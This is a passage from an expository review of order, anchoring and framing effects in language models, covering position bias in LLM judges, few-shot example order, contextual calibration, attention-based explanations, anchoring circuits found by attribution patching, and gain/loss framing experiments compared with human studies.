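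Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. Their measure of position bias is

|*P*(first answer wins) − 0.5|

A judge that always chose the first answer would score 0.5, and a judge with no overall preference would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, Claude Opus 4.6 0.004, GPT-5.4 0.083, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125 and the small Qwen 3 8B 0.192. Qwen 3 8B therefore chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. It was also one of the most consistent judges when asked the same question again, so consistency is no evidence that a judge is unbiased. Norman and colleagues suppressed the reasoning phase in seven of the models, including GPT-5.4, which might show less bias with reasoning on.

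A judge can score close to zero on this average and still change many of its verdicts when the options are swapped. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot replies, counts these changes. Claude Opus 4.6, which had almost no bias in Norman and colleagues' test, changed between 20% and 47% of its verdicts, depending on which quality it was judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed between 12% and 38%.

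The two tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the contrast is how similar the answers are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had models compare texts by how easy they were for students to understand, and found position bias mostly when the texts were close in difficulty. Norman and colleagues found that a median of 9% of verdicts changed on their chatbot answers and 17% on harder pairs with an objectively right answer. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on the harder pairs, which they judged very accurately, so how close a pair is may depend on which model is judging.

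The same judge can also behave very differently depending on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries and found 908 pairs for which swapping the order of the two summaries changed its judgment of them. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for the second summary.

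In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called two identical plain answers a tie in both orders, and order mattered only when one of the answers contained what looked like citations. This suggests that order can change how much weight a judge gives to something else in the answers, so a fixed bonus for one position may be too simple a description of the bias. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because a judge could recognize two identical texts and call a tie even if position would sway it in other cases.

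The usual precaution is to ask for a verdict in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This prevents position bias from deciding the winner, at least between answers that get the same treatment, but it doubles the number of comparisons to run and produces fewer clear verdicts.

### The order of solved examples

Researchers first found large order effects in few-shot examples. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) took four film reviews labelled as positive or negative and put them in all 24 possible orders. Models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families classified new reviews with over 85% accuracy in some orders, but the same models were close to the 50% expected from guessing in others.

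No order was good for every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. The rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of just 0.05. Larger models were less sensitive to order on easy tasks. The standard deviation of the largest GPT-3's accuracy across orders was only 0.6 points on film reviews, but it was still 7.3 points when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

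Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, identified three biases that can cause this:

- Majority label bias favours the label that is most common among the examples.
- Recency bias favours the labels near the end of the prompt.
- Common token bias favours words that were frequent in the training data. When sorting texts into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

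Reordering the examples doesn't change how many have each label, so only recency bias can explain an effect of order alone. Recency bias can also be stronger than majority label bias. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative review, a small version of GPT-3 classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. With a different set of four reviews, changing only the order raised its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

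Favouring the majority label is somewhat reasonable. If someone draws examples at random and three out of four are positive, that is weak evidence that most reviews are positive. Recency would matter for something that changes over time, such as the weather, but film reviews in a random order have no trend, so the last label is no more useful than the others for predicting the next.

More recent models are much less sensitive to the order of examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, and open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets. GPT-5-nano was no steadier, at 2.3 points across orders.

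Li and colleagues conclude that order matters about as much as the choice of examples. Their results support this, but both effects are small, at about 2 points. Some of that is probably noise, because with 500 test questions, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points for a model with 80% accuracy. They didn't test any full-size commercial model.

### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias of a prompt by keeping its examples but replacing the new review with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should assign equal probability to "positive" and "negative" for this input. With one of their prompts, GPT-3 assigned "positive" a probability of 61.8%.

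If *p*ᵢ is the probability of label *i* for the real input and *c*ᵢ its probability for the content-free input, the corrected probability is

*q*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ / *c*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ / *c*ⱼ)

For example, a model might give "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 on the content-free input, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a real review. Dividing gives 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33 for "negative". These add up to 2.19, so the corrected probabilities are

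*q*(positive) = 0.86 / 2.19 ≈ 0.39

*q*(negative) = 1.33 / 2.19 ≈ 0.61

The answer flips from "positive" to "negative". With two labels, the method amounts to moving the threshold for "positive" to 0.7, the probability that label gets when the prompt contains no review.

Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made it more stable. The method works because the three biases mostly shift every answer in the same direction. In one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, raising the threshold for "positive" to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

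The method can't correct a bias that differs from question to question. When Lu and colleagues applied it to the largest GPT-2 model, accuracy was much higher but still varied a lot with the order of the examples. Another problem is that "N/A" may not be perfectly neutral. If a model treats a missing review as a slightly bad sign, calibration will wrongly compensate for that. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging over three content-free inputs, while the batch calibration described earlier uses real questions.

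Zheng and colleagues use the same division to correct for a model's bias toward certain option letters. They rotate the options on a small sample of questions, estimate how much probability each letter gets regardless of the option's content, and divide the model's probabilities by these estimates on the remaining questions. No method seems to work in every case. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested several corrections on tasks with ordered categories, and none of them eliminated position bias.

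### Why position can matter inside a transformer

Almost all of these models are transformers, neural networks in which each token gathers information from other tokens through a process called attention. In most language models attention is causal, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If option A comes before option B, the model's representation of B can include information about A, but its representation of A cannot include information about B. Swapping the options reverses this asymmetry.

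Causal attention can also favour early tokens in a more general way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analyse how this builds up over a model's layers. A toy example with three tokens shows the idea. Let each token take an equal average of itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the third token contains a third of each. But the second token is now half made of the first, and the first is still entirely itself. When the third token averages over them again, its content is

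- first token: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 61%
- second token: (1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 28%
- third token: (1/3) / 3 ≈ 11%

The first token dominates even though no layer gave it extra weight.

Position encoding, which signals where each token is, can have the opposite effect. Many models use encodings that tend to weaken attention between distant tokens. Suppose that in the toy example a token's weight halves with each step of distance. After one layer, the third token is 14% first token, 29% second and 57% third, which is a recency bias. After two layers the shares are nearly even, at 32%, 35% and 33%, and after three the first token has the largest share, at 48%. Wu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between the decay with distance and the accumulating influence of early tokens.

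This shows how the architecture could produce a bias toward the beginning or the end before the model has learned anything about options or examples. It doesn't predict which bias a particular model will have, because real models learn which tokens to attend to and also pass a direct copy of each token's own information from layer to layer. Position alone also can't explain a preference for the letter A that remains when the letters are shuffled. Zheng and colleagues looked for a simple cause in the training data but found different preferences in models of different sizes trained on the same data.

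### Order effects in people

People also respond to order, and elections are a good place to measure this because some jurisdictions vary the order of names on the ballot. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, studied 118 races in Ohio and found reliable order effects in 48% of them. These effects nearly always favoured the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used data from California, which orders candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet. Being listed first gave major-party candidates an extra one to three points in primaries but made no clear difference to them in general elections.

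These effects are about as large as the Claude model's 2.1-point preference for the first of five options, and much smaller than the biases of the worst judges. Like the models' biases, they grow with uncertainty. In Ohio, the first name gained more when the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties and when the race had received little publicity. Voters with a firm preference have little reason to be swayed by the order, and a model that has little uncertainty about an answer usually keeps it when the order changes.

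Order effects probably have different causes in people and in language models. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) suggests that many people settle for the first acceptable option instead of considering them all. This should favour early options in a printed list and later ones in a list read aloud, where the last options are the easiest to remember. A transformer processes every option before it answers, so it can't save effort by ignoring the rest of the list, although it might do something similar when it reasons in writing first. The label bias in GPT-3.5 also has no obvious counterpart on a ballot, where the names usually have no letters beside them.

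Some human order effects aren't clearly mistakes. In a 1948 American survey, 36% of people said the United States should admit communist reporters when this question came first. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The earlier question raised a consideration of fairness that many people might otherwise have missed. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question gives a model no such consideration, because the prompt contains the same options either way.

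## Anchoring on numbers in the prompt

A number that someone has just seen can change their estimate of something unrelated. Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Then they asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

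Psychologists have proposed three main explanations:

- **Insufficient adjustment.** People start at the anchor and move toward plausible values, but stop too soon. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible would stop at 25% on the way up from 10 and at 45% on the way down from 65. If this is right, people who try harder should end up further from the anchor.
- **Selective recall.** Asking whether the figure could be 65% brings to mind facts that would make it high, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts are still in mind when the person makes an estimate. This predicts that a number has more effect when people compare it with the answer than when they merely see it.
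- **Taking the number as a hint.** People assume the number has something to do with the answer. An expert's guess should then move them a lot, and a number they know to be random shouldn't move them at all.

The wheel seems to rule out the third explanation, but it was rigged, and some participants may have suspected that the experimenters chose the number. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that incentives and warnings don't reliably reduce anchoring, which counts against the insufficient adjustment explanation. More than one explanation could be partly true.

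### The anchoring index

The usual measure of anchoring compares how far the estimates move with how far apart the anchors are:

index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, this is

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Huang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical range in human studies.

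Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, put the same question to six small open models. He calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% instead of collecting written answers. He then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and used them to calculate the average answer. The table gives the averages and the index calculated from them.

| | After 10 | After 65 | Index |
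|---|---|---|---|
| People (medians) | 25 | 45 | 0.36 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 63.0 | 1.14 |
| Gemma-2B | 25.7 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 38.0 | 49.8 | 0.22 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32.1 | 42.5 | 0.19 |
| Phi-2 | 24.5 | 34.0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 0.09 |

The models may have seen this famous experiment in their training data, so Valencia-Clavijo left it out of his main analysis. He instead used five similar questions, such as what share of UN members are Asian countries, and tested each with two pairs of anchors. The anchors in each pair were 55 points apart. The average answer was higher after the high anchor in 58 of the 60 comparisons. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift was about 7 points, an index of 0.13.

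Some of this may be repetition, since language models tend to assign extra probability to words already in the prompt. None of the three explanations for anchoring in humans involves this kind of repetition. Llama-2-7B's average answer was always within 6 points of the high anchor, whether that anchor was 65 or 90, but it was often far from the low anchor, so repetition can't explain the whole effect.

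### Which part of the prompt is responsible

Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor contributes compared with the rest of the prompt. He divided each prompt into four fields: the scene (a wheel or spinner), the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. The other three fields can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, he measured how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability of a given answer, then averaged the eight changes. The average is called a Banzhaf value, after a method for measuring voters' power.

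The anchor's average contribution didn't always match the shift in the answers. GPT-Neo's answers moved up with the high anchor on all ten prompts, but on eight of them the high anchor's contribution was smaller than the low anchor's. The two can differ because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contribution over all 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%, so it mostly measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely. An anchor that doubled the probability of every one of these answers would have a large Banzhaf value but wouldn't move the estimate.

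### Forecasts, facts and slot machines

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from a forecasting game. Each prompt included a first hint, such as Tesla's share price the previous Tuesday, followed by a second number, either low or high. GPT-4 had an average anchoring index of about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study of the same questions.

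The effect depended on what the second number was. In the Tesla example, it was that Tuesday's lowest or highest price. The two prices were $17.55 apart, and GPT-4's average answer moved by $4.20, an index of 0.24. When the second number was a forecast from someone at the game, whom Lou and Sun treat as an expert, the models' answers tracked it much more closely. On one question with forecasts 16 apart, GPT-4's answer moved by 12.7 and GPT-4o's by 15.3.

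Following a forecast can be sensible if there is little else to go on. When GPT-4 saw both forecasts for that question, its average answer was 68.5, almost the same as the 68 it gave with neither. But GPT-4o still moved by 15.6 when the prompt told it to ignore the forecast, which is hard to defend as a careful weighing of evidence. (The instruction did describe the forecast as coming from an expert, which may have made it more persuasive.)

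Huang and colleagues tested 11 models with two kinds of anchor. Sixty of their questions first asked for a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The other forty mentioned an unrelated number first. For example, a slot machine stops on 114, and then the model has to estimate the weight of a pelican. On the comparison questions, the average index ranged from 0.28 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

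Unrelated numbers affected the stronger models much less than numbers in comparison questions did. By Huang and colleagues' criteria, GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 37% of the comparison questions and 13% of the questions with unrelated numbers. Both selective recall and taking the number as a hint could explain this difference. The two smallest models showed the reverse pattern, but the measure for unrelated numbers counts any large enough change in the answer, even one away from the anchor. An odd sentence about a slot machine may have changed these models' answers without pulling them toward the number.

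The comparison questions also make anchoring look worse than it is, because their anchors were all between half and twice the true value. So a model that knew nothing about fjords would be right to guess near the anchor of 2,500.

### Confidence

Uncertainty seems to make models easier to anchor, just as it makes them more sensitive to the order of options. A model's confidence also seems to predict its resistance to anchors better than its accuracy does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) summarizes an earlier study, *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026), which found that models could resist an anchor when they were confident and wrong, while models with low confidence were susceptible even when they were accurate.

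The way models turn scores into probabilities suggests why an anchor would affect uncertain answers more than confident ones. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and an anchor adds 1 to the score of the second. If the first answer was ahead by 4, its probability falls from 98% to 95%. If it was ahead by only 0.5, its probability falls from 62% to 38% and the model changes its answer. The calculation is the same whether the first answer is true or false.

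A rational person would also give a hint less weight when already confident, so we can't tell from the role of confidence whether the model is treating the anchor as a hint.

### Tracing the effect inside a model

Owusu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model through which an anchor affects the answer. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. For example, one question has a correct answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. The prompt first mentions a slot machine that landed on one of the anchors, then asks the question. A control prompt replaces the anchor with a string of Xs of the same token length.

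They needed a single number to represent the pull of the anchor, so they used the gap between two of the model's scores:

*m* = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

Suppose *m* is 2.0 with the control prompt and 0.5 with the anchor. The correct option is still ahead, but the anchor has become a much closer competitor. To find out which connections inside the model are responsible, Owusu and colleagues used attribution patching:

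1. Run the model on both prompts and record the values that its components pass to one another.
2. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the change in *m*. The direct method would be to copy one value from one run into the other and recalculate *m*, but this would take far too long for every connection. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the two values by the gradient, which is how steeply *m* changes with that value. If the values differ by 0.4 and *m* falls by 2 per unit, the estimated effect is −0.8.
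3. Repeat the gradient calculation at several points between the two inputs and take the average, because a gradient at a single point can be misleading.
4. Rank the connections by the size of their estimated effects and keep the top few percent. This subset is called a circuit.
5. Test the circuit by running the control prompt again, but with the values from the anchored run everywhere outside the circuit. If the circuit matters, *m* should stay close to its control value.

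The share of the change that the circuit recovers is called its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (*m* with circuit − *m* anchored) / (*m* control − *m* anchored)

If *m* is 1.7 with the circuit in the example above, its faithfulness is (1.7 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 80%.

The experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after instruction tuning. Keeping the top-ranked 5% of connections recovered at least 41% of the change in *m*, and in several cases nearly all of it, while a random 5% recovered almost nothing. Ranking whole components instead of connections worked less well. The effect therefore seems to depend more on how information flows between components than on a few biased components that someone could remove.

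The model mostly uses the same connections for low and high anchors. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections for low anchors were also in the top 5% for high anchors, whereas two random selections would share only about 5%. A circuit found with low anchors also usually worked for high ones. But the model may use some of these connections to answer any multiple-choice question. Comparing the circuits with those for a different multiple-choice task would help show how many of the connections are specific to anchoring.

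Circuits transferred less reliably between the base and instruction-trained versions of a model. In the base Qwen model with low anchors, the model's own circuit recovered 92% of the change, but the circuit from the instruction-trained version recovered only 29%. A fix that worked on a base model might therefore stop working after further training.

### How far these results generalize

All four models are fairly small, and the questions came from a single dataset. The measure *m* also covers only two of the nine options. In the instruction-trained Llama model, the correlation between *m* and the overall shift in answers was 0.18 for high anchors, so that circuit may not explain much of the model's anchoring.

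The number of options also mattered. The instruction-trained Qwen model moved toward both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options but on only 2% with two options, where on average it moved away from the anchor. The same circuits may not be at work when a model writes out an estimate in its own words.

Huang and colleagues had already examined the internals of one of these models, the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, using ten questions on which it had shown anchoring. They added noise to the representations of important words, including the anchor, then restored the original values one place at a time to see which restorations brought back the original answer. Restoring the anchor helped recover the answer only in the first half of the layers, so they describe anchoring as a shallow effect.

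Owusu and colleagues also found that the effect was concentrated in the earlier layers of the Llama models but strongest in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. Anchoring therefore isn't shallow in every model, and it may not be entirely shallow in Llama either. Once later words have picked up information about the anchor, restoring the anchor's own representation no longer makes much difference, even if that information still affects the answer elsewhere in the model.

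### Error or evidence?

Moving toward a number can be the right thing to do. Suppose someone has their own estimate and then hears another from an independent source. If both have errors that follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate gives the source a weight of

*w* = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (source's error)²)

where each error is the typical distance from the truth. If both are typically off by 20 points, *w* is 0.5. If the source is typically off by 60 points, *w* falls to 400 / (400 + 3,600) = 0.1. For a random number it should be 0.

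This weight is also the anchoring index, because if someone gives a source a weight of 0.5, their estimate changes by half as much as the source's number does. An index of 0.36 would be reasonable for a source whose typical error was about a third larger than one's own. A wheel of fortune deserves far less weight than that, but GPT-4's index of 0.24 for the Tesla prices could be reasonable.

By this standard, the shifts that Owusu and colleagues measured are errors, because a slot machine has no bearing on the question. It is less clear whether shifts on the comparison questions are errors, because the number in them may be a real hint, like the one in the teacher's question about the river. A model trained on human writing could have learned to treat such numbers as hints.

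A better test would change only the source of the number, which could be a slot machine, a student's guess, or an expert with a stated record of errors. Experimenters would also measure the model's estimate and uncertainty without any number. If the model treats the number as evidence, its index should be near 0 for the slot machine and rise with the reliability of the source, roughly as the formula predicts. If the index stays about the same whatever the source, the model is responding to the number itself. The results so far suggest something in between, since stronger models mostly discount unrelated numbers but don't ignore them completely.

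Attribution patching could test whether a slot machine's number and an expert's estimate influence a model's answer through largely the same circuit. If they do, and other multiple-choice tasks use different circuits, anchoring would look like the model applying its ability to take advice to an irrelevant number.

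## Describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group had these options:

- **Program A** saves 200 people.
- **Program B** has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

Another group read about the same disease but had these options:

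- Under **Program C**, 400 people die.
- Under **Program D**, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die.

C is A reworded, and D is B reworded. The gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, the same number as the safe program. According to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, 72% of people in the original study chose the safe program when they read about lives saved, but only 22% chose it when they read about deaths.

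### The human effect

The usual explanation is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. On this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit matters less to them than the one before. The wording "200 people will be saved" suggests everyone dying as the reference point, while "400 people will die" suggests nobody dying.

Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. The options then have these values:

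- Safe program, lives saved: √200 ≈ 14.1
- Gamble, lives saved: 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2
- Safe program, deaths: −√400 = −20
- Gamble, deaths: −2/3 × √600 ≈ −16.3

The safe program has the higher value when people think about lives saved, and the gamble has the higher value when they think about deaths. In prospect theory, losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, but this doesn't cause the switch, because each group compares either two gains or two losses. Doubling both loss values would still leave the gamble with the higher value.

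Psychologists often express the difference between two proportions as Cohen's *h*:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

For 72% and 22%, *h* is about 1.05. Later estimates are smaller. *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (Kühberger, 1998) pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 studies and found an average Cohen's *d*, a measure on a similar scale, of about 0.31. The size depended on the design of the task, and the disease problem tends to produce larger effects. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* cites a value of 0.60 from a large replication project and 0.61 from a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries. An *h* of 0.61 would result, for example, if 65% of people chose the safe program under the gain wording and 35% under the loss wording, a gap of 30 points.

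The wording doesn't always reverse the majority's choice. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a recent replication of another of Tversky and Kahneman's gain-loss problems, 84% of people avoided the risk when the problem concerned gains and 56% did when it concerned losses. Psychologists also dispute whether the two descriptions in the disease problem are equivalent, though *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports an effect even when both descriptions are complete.

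### Similar effects with different names

The disease problem uses risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a safe option and a gamble. Attribute framing describes one feature of something in a positive or negative way, such as calling minced beef 75% lean or 25% fat. Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, estimated an average *d* of 0.26 for attribute framing and 0.44 for risky-choice framing. The earlier startup question seems closer to attribute framing, because it gives the chance of one outcome in positive or negative terms and offers no guaranteed alternative.

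In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested something similar with stereotypes. One of their examples compares "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men". In a test where the prompt didn't contain enough information to answer, eight fairly small models showed about twice as much bias on average when the question was worded negatively. But in a test that counted harmful replies, all eight produced more of them when the wording was positive, so negative wording doesn't increase bias in general. The two stereotypes also aren't strictly equivalent, since someone could believe that women are more emotional without believing that they are less rational.

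A question can also suggest an answer, as "Is this a consumer dispute?" does, unlike "What kind of dispute is this?" This differs from gain-loss framing because the wording introduces a possible answer instead of redescribing the same outcomes.

Prompts that look equivalent may differ in what they state outright. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two versions of an imaginary vote. The first version states that anyone who chooses A will survive, and anyone who chooses B will die if fewer than half choose B. The second states that B voters die if most people choose A, but everyone survives if most choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. Wang and Zhang call the versions logically equivalent, but only the first states outright that A is always safe, and only the second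 that a majority for B saves everyone. Some of the difference may therefore come from what each prompt leaves the model to infer.

### Six models and four gambles

Chandramouli and Gernand modeled four scenarios on the disease problem, each with something different at risk: 600 people in an outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 units of city equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option always saves a third, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. In the outbreak and the storm, the gamble has a 1-in-3 chance of success. In the other two scenarios, the chance is unknown but plausibly between 10% and 50%.

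The original scenarios described outcomes as gains for the outbreak and the fund, and as losses for the storm and the wildfire. With these alone, a model that was more cautious with people than with equipment would appear to have a framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore added a version of each scenario that presented the same facts in the opposite frame.

They tested six models that answered directly. (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), had found reasoning models largely insensitive to the frame.) Each model answered every prompt 30 times. Before choosing, it could open some of seven information cards about the options, with the limit set at 0, 2, 3 or 4 cards. The experiment included two paraphrases of each original scenario and produced 11,519 choices.

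The framing gap is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. With no cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in all 120 runs with gain wording and in 38% of those with loss wording:

100 − 38 = 62 points

The table gives the gap for every model, leaving out the paraphrases.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
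| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models gambled more under loss wording than under gain wording, as people do. Most of the gaps between the two wordings are larger than the typical human gap of about 30 points. The comparison is hard to make, though, because the human gap averages over many people with different attitudes to risk, while each model's gap comes from asking the same model repeatedly.

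GPT-4.1's gap shrank because its share of safe choices under loss wording rose from 38% with no cards to 89% with two, 94% with three and 96% with four. Chandramouli and Gernand counted a gap as small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. They set this standard after their first 360 runs, which included some of GPT-4.1's runs with four cards, and before the rest. GPT-4.1's gap met the standard with four cards, where the interval ran from 0.3 to 9.4 points. The only other gap that met it was Qwen3's with two cards, and that gap grew again when Qwen3 could open more cards.

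The exact wording also mattered. With no cards, the gap differed between the original wording and its two paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Testing only one version of a scenario could therefore misrepresent how sensitive a model generally is to whether outcomes are described as gains or losses.

### Did the information reduce the effect?

Chandramouli and Gernand warn that part of the drop between no cards and two cards may come from a change in the prompt format. With no cards, the model read the scenario and answered immediately. With cards, it first listed the ones it wanted, then read them and answered. The format was the same for two and four cards. From two to four, GPT-4.1's gap still fell by 7 points, while GPT-4o-mini's rose by 30.

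The cards also favoured the safe option. Models mostly opened the ones on reliability and the worst case, which emphasize what could go wrong with the gamble. The worst-case card for the reserve fund describes losing the full $600,000 as likely. GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option every time under gain wording, so any push toward safety could only change its choices under loss wording. This would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the model were just as sensitive to the frame.

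Odds show this more clearly than percentages. Dividing the odds of a safe choice by eight lowers a 90% rate to 53%, but a 99% rate only to 93%. In Chandramouli and Gernand's statistical model, which also includes the paraphrases, loss wording divided Gemini 2.5 Flash's odds of a safe choice by about eight, both with no cards and with four. The gap between gain and loss wording still fell from 27 to 7 percentage points. The estimate for four cards is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 2 to 30, but it fits the idea that the cards made the model choose the safe option more often without making it much less sensitive to the frame.

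Another possibility is that the models benefited from seeing both frames. For the safe program in the outbreak problem, the benefits card lists 200 people saved and the worst-case card lists 400 people not saved. A model that opened both cards had read the outcome as both a gain and a loss, whatever the wording of the original prompt.

GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit any of these explanations well. Under loss wording, its share of safe choices fell from 60% when it could open two cards to 34% when it could open four, even though most of the cards count against the gamble. With four cards, it opened the benefits card, the only one that points to an advantage of the gamble, much more often, but so did GPT-4.1, which became more cautious.

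The experiment also included 198 students, who saw only the original four scenarios and decided for themselves how many cards to open. When they had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. There was no clear difference when they had opened more. However, every student saw the two gain scenarios first and the two loss scenarios last, so the design can't separate the effect of wording from the effects of topic, order and fatigue. Students opened all four cards in 54% of the gain decisions but only 34% of the loss decisions, which suggests that some were losing interest. Chandramouli and Gernand conclude that the comparison can't show whether information reduces framing effects in people.

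### The problem of memorized problems

Many psychology texts describe the disease problem, often along with its results. A model trained on these texts could reproduce the human pattern from memory, which would make it seem more sensitive to framing than it is on unfamiliar choices. If the model has instead learned that the two versions are supposed to be equivalent, it may answer them consistently but still be inconsistent on other problems.

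Some of Chandramouli and Gernand's results give reason for suspicion. Across all the runs with cards, not counting paraphrases, GPT-4.1 chose the gamble only 25 times, and 24 of those were in the mirrored outbreak, where 400 people "will die for certain". GPT-4o's remaining gap also came mostly from this scenario. The scenario most resembles the loss version of the textbook problem, but it is also the only one that mentions deaths. Either could explain the result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

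Mirrored scenarios prevent a difference between topics from looking like a framing effect, but they don't prevent recall, because mirroring one half of the disease problem produces the other half. New scenarios are more useful for preventing recall. In the original four scenarios, the loss wordings concerned only a storm and a wildfire, and without cards every model still chose the safe option at least 23 points less often than in the two gain scenarios. Memory of the disease story alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

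A model could still recognize the structure of these scenarios because they all use the familiar 600, 200 and 400. Changing the numbers would make the test stronger. For example, the safe program could save 100 people while the gamble had a 1/2 chance of saving 600, or 300 on average. A model that chose the safe program whenever the prompt mentioned lives saved might be repeating the textbook answer, though it might also be very cautious.

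### High-stakes advice

Zhang and colleagues used scenarios that models are unlikely to have seen. GPT-5 drafted them, and the researchers selected and revised 240 about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Each scenario came with four chances of success: 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

The frame changed the recommendation in about a third of the matched sets. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Only 42 of the 6,644 matched sets (0.6%) switched between "yes" and "no", so the frame mainly affected whether the model committed to an answer. Users would probably still notice the difference, since three annotators who didn't know which frame a reply came from judged that replies to loss wordings made the plan sound riskier and gave more direct guidance.

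The models also rated the risk of each plan from 1 to 5. Describing a 20% chance of success as an 80% chance of failure raised this rating by an average of 0.54 points, but describing an 80% chance of success as a 20% chance of failure raised it by only 0.11.

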